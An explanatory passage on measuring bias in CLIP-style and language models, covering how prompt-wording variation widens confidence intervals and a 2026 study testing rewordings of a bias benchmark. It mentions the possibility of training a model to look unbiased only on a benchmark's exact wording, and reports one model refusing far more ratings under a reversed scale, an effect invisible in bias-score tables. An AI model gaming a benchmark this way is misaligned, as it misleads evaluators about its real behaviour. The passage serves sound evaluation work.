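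Suppose that resampling the pictures alone gives the mean gap a standard error of 0.00024. The interval then runs from about 0.0002 to 0.0011, and the researcher would report a bias towards X. The gaps vary across the ten wordings with a standard deviation of 0.0013, which adds a standard error of 0.0013 / √10 ≈ 0.0004. The two sources combine to

√(0.00024² + 0.00041²) ≈ 0.00048

and the interval widens to between −0.0003 and 0.0016. It now includes zero. More pictures would hardly help, since most of the uncertainty comes from the wordings. With only ten of them, even this interval is probably too narrow.

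The interval also assumes that the ten wordings are a fair sample of some larger set, but the mean gap depends on how many wordings of each type are included. Adding six more like the last three, with similar gaps, would bring it almost to zero. Sorting the prompts by type is more informative here than any average, because all three prompts about what a picture evokes favour Y and all the others favour X. The researcher should report that pattern and test new prompts of both types to see whether it holds.

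*Seeing Is Locating* (2026) reports a check of this kind for language models, because a developer could train a model to look unbiased on a published benchmark's exact wording. Two models rated 500 locations on qualities such as how intelligent the residents are, using the original template and four variants. Neither model was less biased specifically under the original template. But when the rating scale was reversed, one model, GPT-6 Luna, refused to rate intelligence for 61% of locations given as coordinates, up from 10%. This was the largest effect of the rewording, and it would not have appeared in a table of bias scores that left out refusals.

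For a CLIP-style model, the check takes very little compute. The image embeddings stay the same, so running a 50-word test in ten wordings means passing only 500 short texts through the text encoder.
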